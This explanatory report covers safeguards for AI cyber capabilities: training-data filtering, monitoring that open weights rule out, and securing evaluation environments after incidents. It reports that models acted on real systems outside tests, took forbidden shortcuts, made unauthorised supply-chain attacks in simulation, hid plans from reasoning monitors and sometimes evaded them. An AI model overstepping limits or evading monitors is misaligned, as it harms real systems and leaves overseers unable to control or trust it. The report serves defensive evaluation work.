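Filtering training data has an advantage over a classifier because its effects stay in the model's weights. A classifier is a separate program that runs on the developer's servers, so people who run the model on their own machines can leave it out. Trained refusals are also part of the weights, but anyone with the weights can train the model further and may be able to weaken the refusals.

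AISI studied open-weight biology models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not survive further training. Filtering may be even less durable for hacking, because hacking depends more on general programming skill and public examples of it are plentiful.

Downloadable weights also rule out nearly all monitoring. The developer doesn't see the prompts, can't connect suspicious requests from one user, and has no account to suspend. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't stop people from using the old one. OpenAI could strengthen its classifiers between February and September because every request passed through its own systems. Moonshot lost that option for K3.1 Pro when the weights became public, on November 4 according to Sebastian Raschka's *How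 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

The developer of an open model has to use tests before release to answer questions that a closed model's developer can leave to monitoring. A score with the safeguards on is of limited use, because attackers can run the model without them. The score with the safeguards off is much closer to the ability that the developer is giving away. Open release also helps defenders, who can run the model on confidential code without sending the code to another company or applying for access.

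### Keeping the tests themselves secure

In mid-2026, models in several evaluations acted on real systems outside the tests. They did so in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-range exercise at AISI in July, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

As usual in its cyber tests, AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. A very capable model was therefore working on a hard problem with few barriers between it and the outside world. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

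Tests at Irregular went wrong for a different reason. The company meant to isolate its CTF-style challenges from the internet, but a set-up error left them connected, as OpenAI (2026) explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. So a policy of offline testing isn't enough unless someone checks that the tests are offline.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. On October 1, 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

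- **Tighter internet access.** Evaluators must now justify a connection for each test, where it used to be the default on cyber ranges, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Real-time monitoring.** AISI's general security systems noticed the July activity on the 28th, three days after it had begun. The new monitoring watches each test as it runs, and can flag or block actions outside its limits.
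- **Redesigned tests.** Designers now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task has a solution within the rules, because errors in some of the July instructions had led agents to believe that there was none.

Critics thought the first change should have been made before the incident. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers considered it obvious that the models should not have had open internet access, especially after a similar incident involving OpenAI. They have a point, but a model tested without web access may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands, and underestimating a dangerous ability is also a safety problem. CAISI's compromise of allowing only approved sites would suit most tests.

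The pause also meant that AISI's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold when OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on September 3. AISI published its Zero Energy results for Astra almost three months later. Insecure testing can therefore leave governments with less of the evidence they need when a high-risk model is released.

Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, applies the same lessons to any organisation that tests models for hacking ability. It recommends giving agents few permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on written instructions or on the model's built-in safeguards. At Irregular, the instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

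Developers are also trying to train models to stay within their limits, with mixed results. After an earlier incident, OpenAI built a test with very hard tasks and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because the two tests involved different temptations. If they are, good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

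OpenAI now monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, both inside the company and in most products that let the model use tools. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not screen actions in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors. Evaluators who test such a model with its safeguards off therefore need barriers that hold even if the model ignores its instructions and the monitor fails to detect this.
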